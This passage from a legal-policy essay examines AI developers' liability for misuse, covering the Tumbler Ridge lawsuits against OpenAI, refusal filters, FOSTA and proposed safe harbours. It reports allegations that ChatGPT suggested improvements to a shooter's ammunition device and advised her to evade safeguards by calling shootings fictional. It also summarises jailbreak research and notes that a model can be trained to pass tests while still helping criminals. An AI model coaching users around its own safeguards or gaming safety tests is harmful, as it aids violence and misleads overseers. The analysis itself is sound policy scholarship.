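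Following the custom is less help to a defendant. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, two tugs without radios, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had predicted the gale. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and reliable device.

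A developer therefore cannot justify a weak filter by showing that its competitors' filters are equally weak if a better one is available. But a stricter filter may block useful answers, whereas a radio receiver took nothing away from anyone. Hand's reasoning applies more easily to safeguards that honest users would hardly notice, such as an alarm that goes off when an agent leaves its test network.

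### Prodigy and the penalty for trying

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud in a share offering. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. In 1991 a federal court had rejected a similar suit against CompuServe, a rival that did not review what its forums carried. The court had compared CompuServe to a bookshop, which is liable for a libel only if it knows or should know about it.

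Prodigy had tried harder. It advertised itself as a service for families, published rules for its bulletin boards, screened posts for offensive words and appointed "board leaders" who could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge, Stuart Ain, held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, responsible even for posts that nobody at the company had read. (Stratton Oakmont's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

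The ruling made it legally safer for a service to delete nothing than to delete some material. Congress responded the next year with Section 230. AOL defeated Kenneth Zeran's suit under the section's best-known clause. A second clause, Section 230(c)(2), protects a service from liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict access to material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. It also protects companies that give others tools to filter such material.

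Section 230(c)(2) should help a developer if a user sues because it closed his account. It may also cover a filter that blocks the model's replies, because this clause, unlike the one in Zeran's case, does not require that somebody else wrote the material. It is less clear whether the clause covers a refusal that the model was trained to make, since the model never writes the material the user wanted. Such suits would usually be weak anyway, because hardly anyone has a legal right to an answer. The clause does not help a developer when the person suing was harmed by a request that the model failed to refuse.

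Ain's ruling moved Prodigy out of the bookshop's legal category because Prodigy moderated. AI developers do not face quite the same penalty for training a model to refuse. A model composes its answers with or without that training, so removing the refusals would not put its developer in the bookshop's category. In a negligence case, the lack of refusals would count against the developer.

A company that reviews conversations can still create legal risk for itself, because it may later have to explain to a jury what it learned. This happened to OpenAI in 2026.

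### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report her, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. She opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

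The law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed the first seven suits in a California federal court in April. The suits allege negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, defective design and unfair competition. According to the complaints, a specialised safety team concluded that the user posed a credible and specific threat to real people and urged managers to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the managers overruled the team. In later complaints, plaintiffs blame executives responsible for public relations (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). By November there were 41 suits, including claims by the provincial government and the school district.

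The plaintiffs also object to what ChatGPT told the shooter. Mother Jones reported, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and had advised her to get round its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If the report is accurate, the trained refusals failed, in addition to the decision about the police.

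OpenAI first argued that the suits belonged in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could let some families recover little more than funeral costs. On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games, and that the company had no duty to warn anyone (McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

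By early December no court had ruled on either argument. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The ruling concerned public access to court records, but her description of the case covers both the model's answers and the failure to call the police.

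### The therapist's duty

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI owed the same duty as a therapist, because ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. He relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

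California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim if they conclude, or by professional standards should conclude, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence. That may mean warning the victim or telling the police. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

If the Tumbler Ridge complaints are accurate, the two cases are closely alike, because in both someone trained to assess danger wanted to act and a superior decided otherwise. OpenAI correctly answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law, but that doesn't settle the question. The state's statute on therapists *limits* their liability to cases where a patient has seriously threatened a reasonably identifiable victim. A company outside the statute doesn't get that limit, and courts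 have found special relationships outside medicine, for example between a jailer and a prisoner.

A less famous part of *Tarasoff* gives OpenAI a better argument. The court held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no duty, although they had questioned Poddar about her, because they had no special relationship with either of them. OpenAI can argue that it was in the same position. It could control Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT, but it could not commit her to hospital or take away her guns. The plaintiffs can reply that the officers met Poddar briefly, while ChatGPT exchanged thousands of messages with Van Rootselaar.

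The plaintiffs may also have to show that the victims were identifiable beforehand. In 1980 the same court heard a case against a county that had released a violent boy who had said he would kill some young child in his neighbourhood. He killed a five-year-old within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had threatened nobody in particular. If Van Rootselaar's messages did not point to particular people or a particular school, even a therapist might have owed her victims no warning under California law.

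Claims about ChatGPT's answers avoid most of these difficulties. In 2021 California's supreme court confirmed that when a defendant did not create the risk, a plaintiff needs to show a special relationship, or something like it, to establish a duty to protect. A company whose product made a killer more capable has arguably added to the risk, so the ordinary duty of care would apply. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the answers contributed to the deaths, which is probably harder than proving that a call to the police could have prevented them.

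### Careless rescues and later repairs

The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it began looking for dangerous users. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers someone who undertakes a service for another that he should recognise as necessary to protect third parties. If he performs it carelessly, he can be liable for their physical injuries, but only if

- his carelessness increased the risk,
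- he had taken over a duty that the other person owed them, or
- somebody relied on him and suffered harm as a result.

In 2003 Florida's supreme court applied this rule to a power company that had agreed to maintain streetlights. A truck had killed a fourteen-year-old boy near a light that was out as he walked to his school bus before dawn, and the court held that the company owed him a duty of care. Consolidated Edison had owed Julius Strauss no such duty after the New York blackout, so a utility's immunity may depend on what it has promised to do and on which state's law applies.

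The rule fits Tumbler Ridge less well. OpenAI reviewed accounts largely to enforce its own terms, which may not count as a service to anyone else. Closing the account without reporting it probably left the town in no more danger than if OpenAI had never reviewed it. In 2000 California's supreme court rejected a claim by a man injured at an intersection where a builder had been slow to install traffic signals, because the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous than before. The Canadian police also could not have relied on reports that nobody had promised them.

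Victims may be able to show reliance in future. O'Leary's letter promised Canada a direct point of contact for its police and better detection of banned users who return, so victims will have a stronger argument if OpenAI carelessly fails to report to the police next time.

O'Leary also wrote that under OpenAI's current criteria, the company would report the account it closed in June 2025. Any plaintiff would want a jury to hear that, but Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't discouraged from making repairs. A judge may admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

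Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury. O'Leary's letter of 26 February describes work on looser criteria that began "several months ago". If OpenAI adopted the new criteria before the shooting on 10 February, the rule would not exclude evidence of them. The plaintiffs could then ask why OpenAI had not applied them to accounts it had already closed. In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to apply the new criteria to messages flagged over the previous year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

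If a developer releases a version that refuses a dangerous request but keeps selling the old one, a person later injured with the old version's help can use the new version as evidence of a defect, because it existed before the injury. If the developer fixed the model only after the injury, a federal court would usually not admit the fix as proof of a defect. California's state courts do not apply their similar rule to strict product liability claims, so the plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases against OpenAI may be able to use later improvements, while the Tumbler Ridge families, who sued in federal court, probably cannot.

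### The privacy objection

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argues that making chatbot companies liable for not reporting users would encourage them to watch everybody more closely. If the reporting threshold were low, police could investigate people over what they had typed in private. He also doubts the duty would stop at chatbots, since other companies handle people's emails, texts and stored documents.

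Software that looks for dangerous users can flag far more harmless people than attackers. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning an attack. If the software catches 450 of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000, it will also flag about 50,000 harmless people, and fewer than 1 per cent of flagged users will be planning an attack. If human reviewers clear 98 per cent of the harmless users and the police visit the rest, they will still visit about 1,000 people who were writing thrillers or venting their anger.

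This is a strong argument against reporting every automatic flag, but it is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, because human reviewers had read the messages and, according to the plaintiffs, two of them wanted to contact the police. A duty to report users trained staff have already judged dangerous would require no extra surveillance, but it might lead developers to review fewer conversations.

Congress has created a duty of this kind for child sexual abuse material. Online services must report material they know about but need not search for it. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, contrasts OpenAI, which sets its own threshold for reporting violence, with banks, which must follow a legal standard for reporting transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism. The comparison is imperfect because a bank's report normally goes to analysts at a government agency,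 while a report of an imminent shooting sends officers to somebody's home. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) supports a reporting law and proposes that experts screen messages first. It concedes that police visits can escalate and that a law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

American privacy law seems to leave developers fairly free to report users. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. Where the Act does apply, it still lets a provider alert American authorities to an emergency that threatens someone's life. In a copyright case, another federal judge thought users had weaker privacy interests in chats they had voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI than in secretly recorded telephone calls (Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user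 conversation logs in discovery*). But he was deciding whether lawyers could examine 20 million logs with identifying details removed, which is much less intrusive than giving the police a user's name.

Geist would start by making companies publish their reporting thresholds and the number of reports they make. He thinks a company should be judged by its processes and whether it followed them. Publication would also help courts, because plaintiffs can hardly prove what other developers do when they find a threat. But a company cannot have a complete defence just because it followed its own process. Even a threshold that the whole industry shares may be too high, as the tug owners' custom was too lax. OpenAI has replaced the threshold it used in June 2025.

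### Does the power to refuse defeat neutrality?

Utilities can turn customers away too, so a developer's ability to do so does not show that it cannot be neutral, though critics of the utility comparison sometimes argue that it does. A telephone company can disconnect a customer who doesn't pay, and must disconnect an illegal gambling line after proper notice from law enforcement. Cox also cut off internet customers over unpaid bills, and the Supreme Court still did not hold it responsible for what its other customers downloaded.

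A better argument is that a developer's system evaluates each request. A telephone company decides whether to accept a customer, then carries whatever that customer says. A model may help someone with a tax return, then refuse their next question because of what it means. Because the developer chose in advance which kinds of request to treat differently, it cannot claim, as the telephone company could, that the content was not its concern.

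This argument needs a qualification, because American telephone companies also assess individual calls, using software to block suspected robocalls. Few people think this makes them responsible for every swindler who gets through. But the software mostly relies on the origin and number of calls, not on what the caller says. And when it misses a swindler, the company has only carried his words, whereas a model that fails to refuse him writes his script.

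Judging requests does not by itself make a developer liable. A newspaper editor judges every letter, and a bookseller may refuse to stock a murder manual, but an injured person still has to show that the editor or bookseller breached a duty. A developer that judges requests can't argue that it had no say over the content, but the plaintiff must still prove carelessness or a defect.

The developer may lose the excuse of indifference only for some subjects. If it has trained a model to consider whether a request involves weapons, it can hardly claim to be indifferent to weapons. It might still claim to be neutral between customers who want help with opposing political speeches, provided the model helps both. A utility's duty to treat customers equally could apply to those requests without applying to requests for help with bombs.

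With open weights, the developer makes its judgement once, before release. It is neutral towards later users because it cannot tell them apart. But it chose to give up control over who uses the model, and a court could still ask whether it took enough care in releasing that particular model.

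## How each liability rule affects the incentive to train refusals

Training a model to refuse more requests prevents some crimes but also turns away some honest users. If the developer had to pay for every crime committed with its model but lost little by refusing honest users, it would train the model to refuse too much. If the law made the developer immune, it would have little reason to train refusals at all.

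### Two filters

In an invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Answering a harmful request does $50,000 of damage to a stranger. Answering a harmless one is worth $20 to society, including $1 that the developer earns. Two filters are available, and neither costs anything to run. Filter A stops 80 per cent of the harm and refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests, while Filter B stops 95 per cent and refuses 30 per cent.

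| | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to strangers | $5 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Value of harmless answers lost | $0 | $400,000 | $6 million |
| **Total cost to society** | **$5 million** | **$1.4 million** | **$6.25 million** |
| Developer's cost under immunity | $0 | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Developer's cost under strict liability | $5 million | $1.02 million | $550,000 |
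| Developer's cost under accurate negligence | $5 million | $20,000 | $300,000 |

For society, Filter A is the best choice and Filter B is worse than no filter. A developer immune from liability pays for none of the damage but loses $1 on each needless refusal, so it uses no filter. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the damage but loses only a twentieth of the value of the refused answers, so it chooses Filter B.

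Under negligence, a court that applied Hand's formula accurately would require A, which prevents $4 million of damage at a cost of $400,000. It would not require B, which prevents another $750,000 of damage but costs another $5.6 million in lost answers. The developer therefore installs A and owes nothing. The developer would also choose A under the risk-utility test in products liability, for the same reason. Vicarious liability for an agent's wrongs would push the developer towards B, because its own care would be no defence.

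These results depend on two amounts. Call the developer's own cost for each harmful answer c, and its loss on each needless refusal v. The developer will choose

- no filter if c < 250v
- Filter A if 250v < c < 18,700v
- Filter B if c > 18,700v

Under strict liability c is $50,000, so a developer that earns $1 an answer chooses B, while one that earns $3 chooses A. Strict liability therefore does less damage to an expensive specialist service than to a cheap or free chatbot.

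The best filter also depends on the subject. If each harmful answer did more than about $373,000 of damage, B would be better for society, and a negligence court should require it. Help with a pathogen could easily do that much damage, but help with picking a lock rarely would, so a developer could sensibly use a strict filter for biology and a lenient one for locks.

### When courts make mistakes and developers run out of money

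Juries will not apply Hand's formula as accurately as the table assumes. If they wrongly blame the developer in more than 28 per cent of cases when it uses Filter A, but never when it uses Filter B, then B is cheaper for the developer. Legal fees also favour B. Twenty people are injured despite Filter A and five despite Filter B. If all of them sue and each suit costs more than about $18,700 to defend, the developer saves money with B even if it wins every case. A suit that gets past its early stages can easily cost more than that. A negligence rule therefore leads the developer to choose Filter A only if judges dismiss weak claims early.

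Other victims never sue, perhaps because they don't know that a criminal used a model. If fewer than 37 per cent of victims recovered their losses under strict liability, the developer would choose A instead of B. Missed claims matter less under negligence, because A costs so little that the developer would install it even if only one injury in 200 led to a successful claim.

Concern for its reputation can make even a developer that is immune from liability careful. If each harmful answer cost it more than $250 in lost business, it would install A. Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the damages they pay. But immunity would prevent many of the lawsuits that expose bad conduct. Customers notice needless refusals immediately but seldom hear about injured strangers, so market pressure alone probably produces too few refusals.

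A developer with little money may ignore strict liability. In this example, a developer worth less than about $550,000 would do best with no filter, because it would lose at least as much by installing either filter as by going bankrupt. Under negligence, it could avoid bankruptcy by spending $20,000 on Filter A. As with Ramakrishnan's three safety programmes, negligence gives the developer a reason to take care only when reasonable care costs less than the developer stands to lose.

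One clear advantage of strict liability is that it rewards developers for inventing better filters. Suppose research could produce a Filter C that stops 95 per cent of the harm and refuses only 2 per cent of harmless requests. Under strict liability, Filter C would cut the developer's costs from $550,000 to $270,000, so the developer would pay up to $280,000 for the research. Under negligence, a developer that uses Filter A already owes nothing, so it would gain nothing from inventing Filter C, and juries might then expect it to use Filter C. A plaintiff could argue that the developer was careless not to do the research, but it is hard to prove what the research would have found.

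### How real refusals perform

Real models have differed about as much as the two filters. In 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to developers, published FORTRESS, a test with 500 dangerous requests written by experts, each paired with a harmless one on a similar subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risk but 22 for over-refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 for risk and only 1 for over-refusal. OpenAI's o1 did fairly well on both, with 22 for risk and 5 for over-refusal. Because the harmless requests resemble dangerous ones, a model that refuses a fifth of them may still answer nearly all ordinary questions.

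Some newer filters are much better than Filter A at blocking harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They cut the success rate of a set of machine-written jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. Running them took about 24 per cent more computing power. In January 2026 Anthropic described a version that needed much less computing power and refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Filters for hacking may not do so well, because attackers and defenders ask the same questions, whereas few honest users need detailed help with nerve agents.

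Determined people still get past safeguards. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its filters in February 2025, four of 339 participants passed all eight levels within a week. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts had needed ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological questions in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. They broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. A filter that stops 80 per cent of harm this month may stop much less once attackers have studied it, so a court should ask how the developer kept it up to date.

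A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on filters, so it may remove dangerous material from the training data. Removing material on cyberattacks would make the model less useful to criminals, but also to the security workers who repair flaws. Strict liability would give a developer a reason to remove a great deal of material, if victims could show which model the attacker had used.

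OpenAI has tried to reduce the burden that refusals place on honest users. With GPT-5 in August 2025, it began training models to give the safe part of an answer instead of complying fully or refusing. Someone who asks for the exact current needed to light a firework might get general safety advice and a suggestion to check the manufacturer's instructions. OpenAI found that this training made the model more helpful than training it to refuse, and made its remaining mistakes less severe.

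Partial answers can change which filter is best. If both filters gave partial answers worth $18, compared with $20 for a full answer, and these didn't help criminals, Filter B would cost society about $850,000 and Filter A about $1.04 million. A careful developer would then use B. But a partial answer, unlike a flat refusal, may help a criminal a little. Strict liability would therefore discourage partial answers on risky subjects, while negligence would allow them if they were reasonable.

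### What websites did after FOSTA

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), a 2018 American law, shows how companies behave when they become liable for their users' crimes. It removed part of websites' Section 230 immunity and made it a crime to run an online service with the intent to promote prostitution. People injured by the most serious offences, such as those in which the operator recklessly disregarded sex trafficking, could sue for damages.

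Craigslist closed its personal ads two days after the Senate passed FOSTA, although many were lawful. Reddit also deleted content pre-emptively, and Google removed adult content from people's Google Drive accounts, according to Lane and Olanrewaju (2025), in *The Impact of a Bad [Flawed] Internet Law*, a report for a digital rights group that opposes FOSTA. A letter from Senator Warren's office cites a 2024 survey of 440 sex workers, almost 80 per cent of whom had lost an account on at least one platform. That figure does not show how many would have lost accounts without FOSTA.

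FOSTA's effect on crime is harder to measure because federal agents seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, five days before the bill became law. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that nobody could separate the effects of the two events on the market. Craigslist's decision is better evidence about the law's effects because it came two weeks before the seizure.

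*More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (Goldman, 2022) summarises a study which found that the number of commercial sex advertisements soon recovered, mostly on offshore sites. Police also lost a source of evidence. According to GAO, Backpage had generally responded to legal requests, and the FBI became much less able to find victims and traffickers after the site closed. The advertising totals do not distinguish children from adults, so FOSTA may still have protected some children.

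Companies reacted to the threat of liability under FOSTA long before anyone won a case. By March 2021, prosecutors had brought one case under the offence it created, and no victim had won damages. FOSTA also required proof of intent, which is harder for a plaintiff to show than carelessness. If companies removed lawful material even under that rule, a vague negligence standard could lead AI developers to train models to refuse too much, even where a court applying the standard correctly would not have held them liable.

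Craigslist's response to FOSTA is only a partial guide to how AI developers would respond to liability. FOSTA's most serious offence carries up to 25 years in prison, which frightens executives more than a damages claim against their company. Craigslist could also close its personal ads without harming its main business. An AI developer cannot stop answering questions altogether, but it can drop a subject that earns little, such as drug doses or suicide prevention. It would most resemble Craigslist if it refused a whole sensitive subject because checking each request would cost more than the subject earns.

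A user who gets a refusal may switch to a foreign service or run an open-weight model, where no American developer can see his messages. Some criminals would find these alternatives too weak or too hard to use, so refusals would still do some good. But the more capable the alternatives are, the less harm a strict filter prevents for each legitimate request it refuses.

### Why a developer might not want to know

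All these comparisons assume that the developer knows how often its model helps criminals, but liability gives the developer a reason not to find out. A test showing that the model gives dangerous advice could help a victim prove that the model caused her injury. It could also show that the developer knew of the danger, which might lead a jury to award punitive damages.

Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but Ramakrishnan thinks it may be stronger for AI developers. Federal agencies can require tests or disclosures from makers of cars, chemicals and household goods. Society also depends more on AI developers to investigate their own products, because these developers employ many of the leading experts and some of the worst risks are still poorly understood.

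Strict liability would not remove the problem, because proof of bad conduct would still increase damages. Proof that the model had caused an injury would be worth even more to a plaintiff, who would no longer have to show carelessness, so the developer would have more reason to avoid records that link its model to crimes. Publishing the weights is one way to avoid them, since victims of a cyberattack can seldom show which open-weight model the attacker used. Negligence law gives some protection against this tactic, because a jury could find it careless to choose the riskier form of release without a good reason.

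A developer that avoids testing also takes a legal risk, because courts consider what a careful company would have known as well as what the developer knew. Good test results can also help its defence. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish many unflattering results, perhaps because customers, governments and their own researchers expect it. But a developer can satisfy those groups with standard tests and still avoid testing whatever worries its lawyers most.

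### Safe harbours for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) details the bargain that Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, has suggested. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join it. A certified developer would have no tort liability for harm from other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifier found it had broken the standards. It would still be liable if its own model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

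Ball argues that intelligence has too many uses for its supplier to be held responsible for all of them. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds and sells spring water that gives the drinker human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything drinkers later did with it, nobody would stay in the business for long. The analogy fits open weights fairly well but fits a developer that runs its own model less well, because that developer, unlike the water seller, can see what each customer asks for and refuse particular requests.

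Ball's practical objections to lawsuits are stronger. Victims tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the most blameworthy. If a start-up builds an unsafe agent on a large developer's model, they have more reason to sue the large developer. Juries with no expertise would also set the first standards, based on whichever cases reached them. Ball adds that negligence would amount to strict liability for open weights, since a plaintiff could always argue that a closed model would have been safer. That overstates the danger, because a court should also weigh the benefits of publishing the weights.

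A good certifier could do what the accurate court does in the two-filter example. It could require Filter A before anyone was hurt, and the developer would no longer need Filter B as protection against a mistaken jury. The certifier could also examine unfavourable test results without exposing the developer to a misuse claim, which would reduce the developer's incentive not to investigate.

A bad certifier would accept a filter that stops very little. Certifiers would compete for developers' business and might do so by being lenient. Under Ball's proposal, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But if one certifier covered most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once. Certifiers would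 also need experts from the industry they audit. Ball suggests making those experts sell their shares in developers and limiting how many such experts a certifier can employ.

Under a full safe harbour, victims of misuse could recover nothing from a developer that had been careless but not grossly so, though a government fund could compensate them. Ball notes that victims receive roughly half the money paid out in American tort cases, compared with about 85 per cent under the federal vaccine compensation programme. He also offers weaker versions of the safe harbour. One would cover only incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Under another, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless a victim proved otherwise. The presumption is the better choice while certifiers are untested, because a lawsuit could still expose a bad standard.

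### Illinois: a published plan or an audit

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, introduced by Senator Bill Cunningham in February 2026, would require much less of developers in return for immunity. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from a frontier model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

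OpenAI supported the bill. The case for it is that one jury could bankrupt a useful company after a disaster nobody intended, and that a published plan lets outsiders see what the company has promised. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. Elena Gurevich, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objected that it would reduce liability to "compliance rituals".

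The critics are right about the incentive. A developer could publish a plan with no filter and still be immune, unless a court found the omission reckless. A court might find it reckless if the developer knew that a $20,000 filter would prevent $4 million of damage. That finding would be less likely if the developer had never measured the danger, so the bill would give developers another reason not to investigate.

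Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That liability would give developers a reason to install filters against harm to children as well as describe them in a plan. But if the liability were strict, developers might also block teenagers' harmless health questions.

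Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The largest developers must publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or 24 if the danger is imminent. According to the Legal Examiner, the Act gives injured people no new way to sue.

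California and New York have laws similar to Illinois's but do not require audits (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* compares the three). Representative Daniel Didech, who supports the Illinois Act, compared it in the Daily Herald to the safeguards governments built around cars, electricity and air travel. Reed (2026) reports the opposing view in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*.

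### Mandatory testing

In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the best way to govern AI. He has since changed his mind because highly dangerous abilities are emerging, and he now wants the law to require independent safety checks. A legal duty to test directly addresses the incentive not to investigate, since a developer could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

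He also suggests ways to make lawsuits encourage testing. A legislature could require extra damages from a developer that injured someone after failing to look for the harm, disclose it or hire independent evaluators. It could also make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used. Once one company had invented Filter C, this second rule would push others to adopt it quickly, but it would also push them to copy a rival's Filter B. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough without mandatory checks.

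Ball worries that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that its rules would become more and more complex. A developer can also train its model just to pass the tests, so that it refuses the examiner's questions but not a criminal's rewording of them. An auditor can reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret and paying skilled people to attack the model, as the UK institute does.

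What the auditor measures will affect how much models refuse. If it counts only dangerous answers, Filter B will look better than Filter A, and a model that refuses everything will look best. The auditor should also report how many harmless requests the model refuses and how helpful its partial answers are. The three state laws concentrate on the most severe harms, where a strict filter is most likely to do more good than harm. They leave a developer's decisions about everyday questions, such as how a lock works or how much of a medicine is safe, mainly to the market and tort law.
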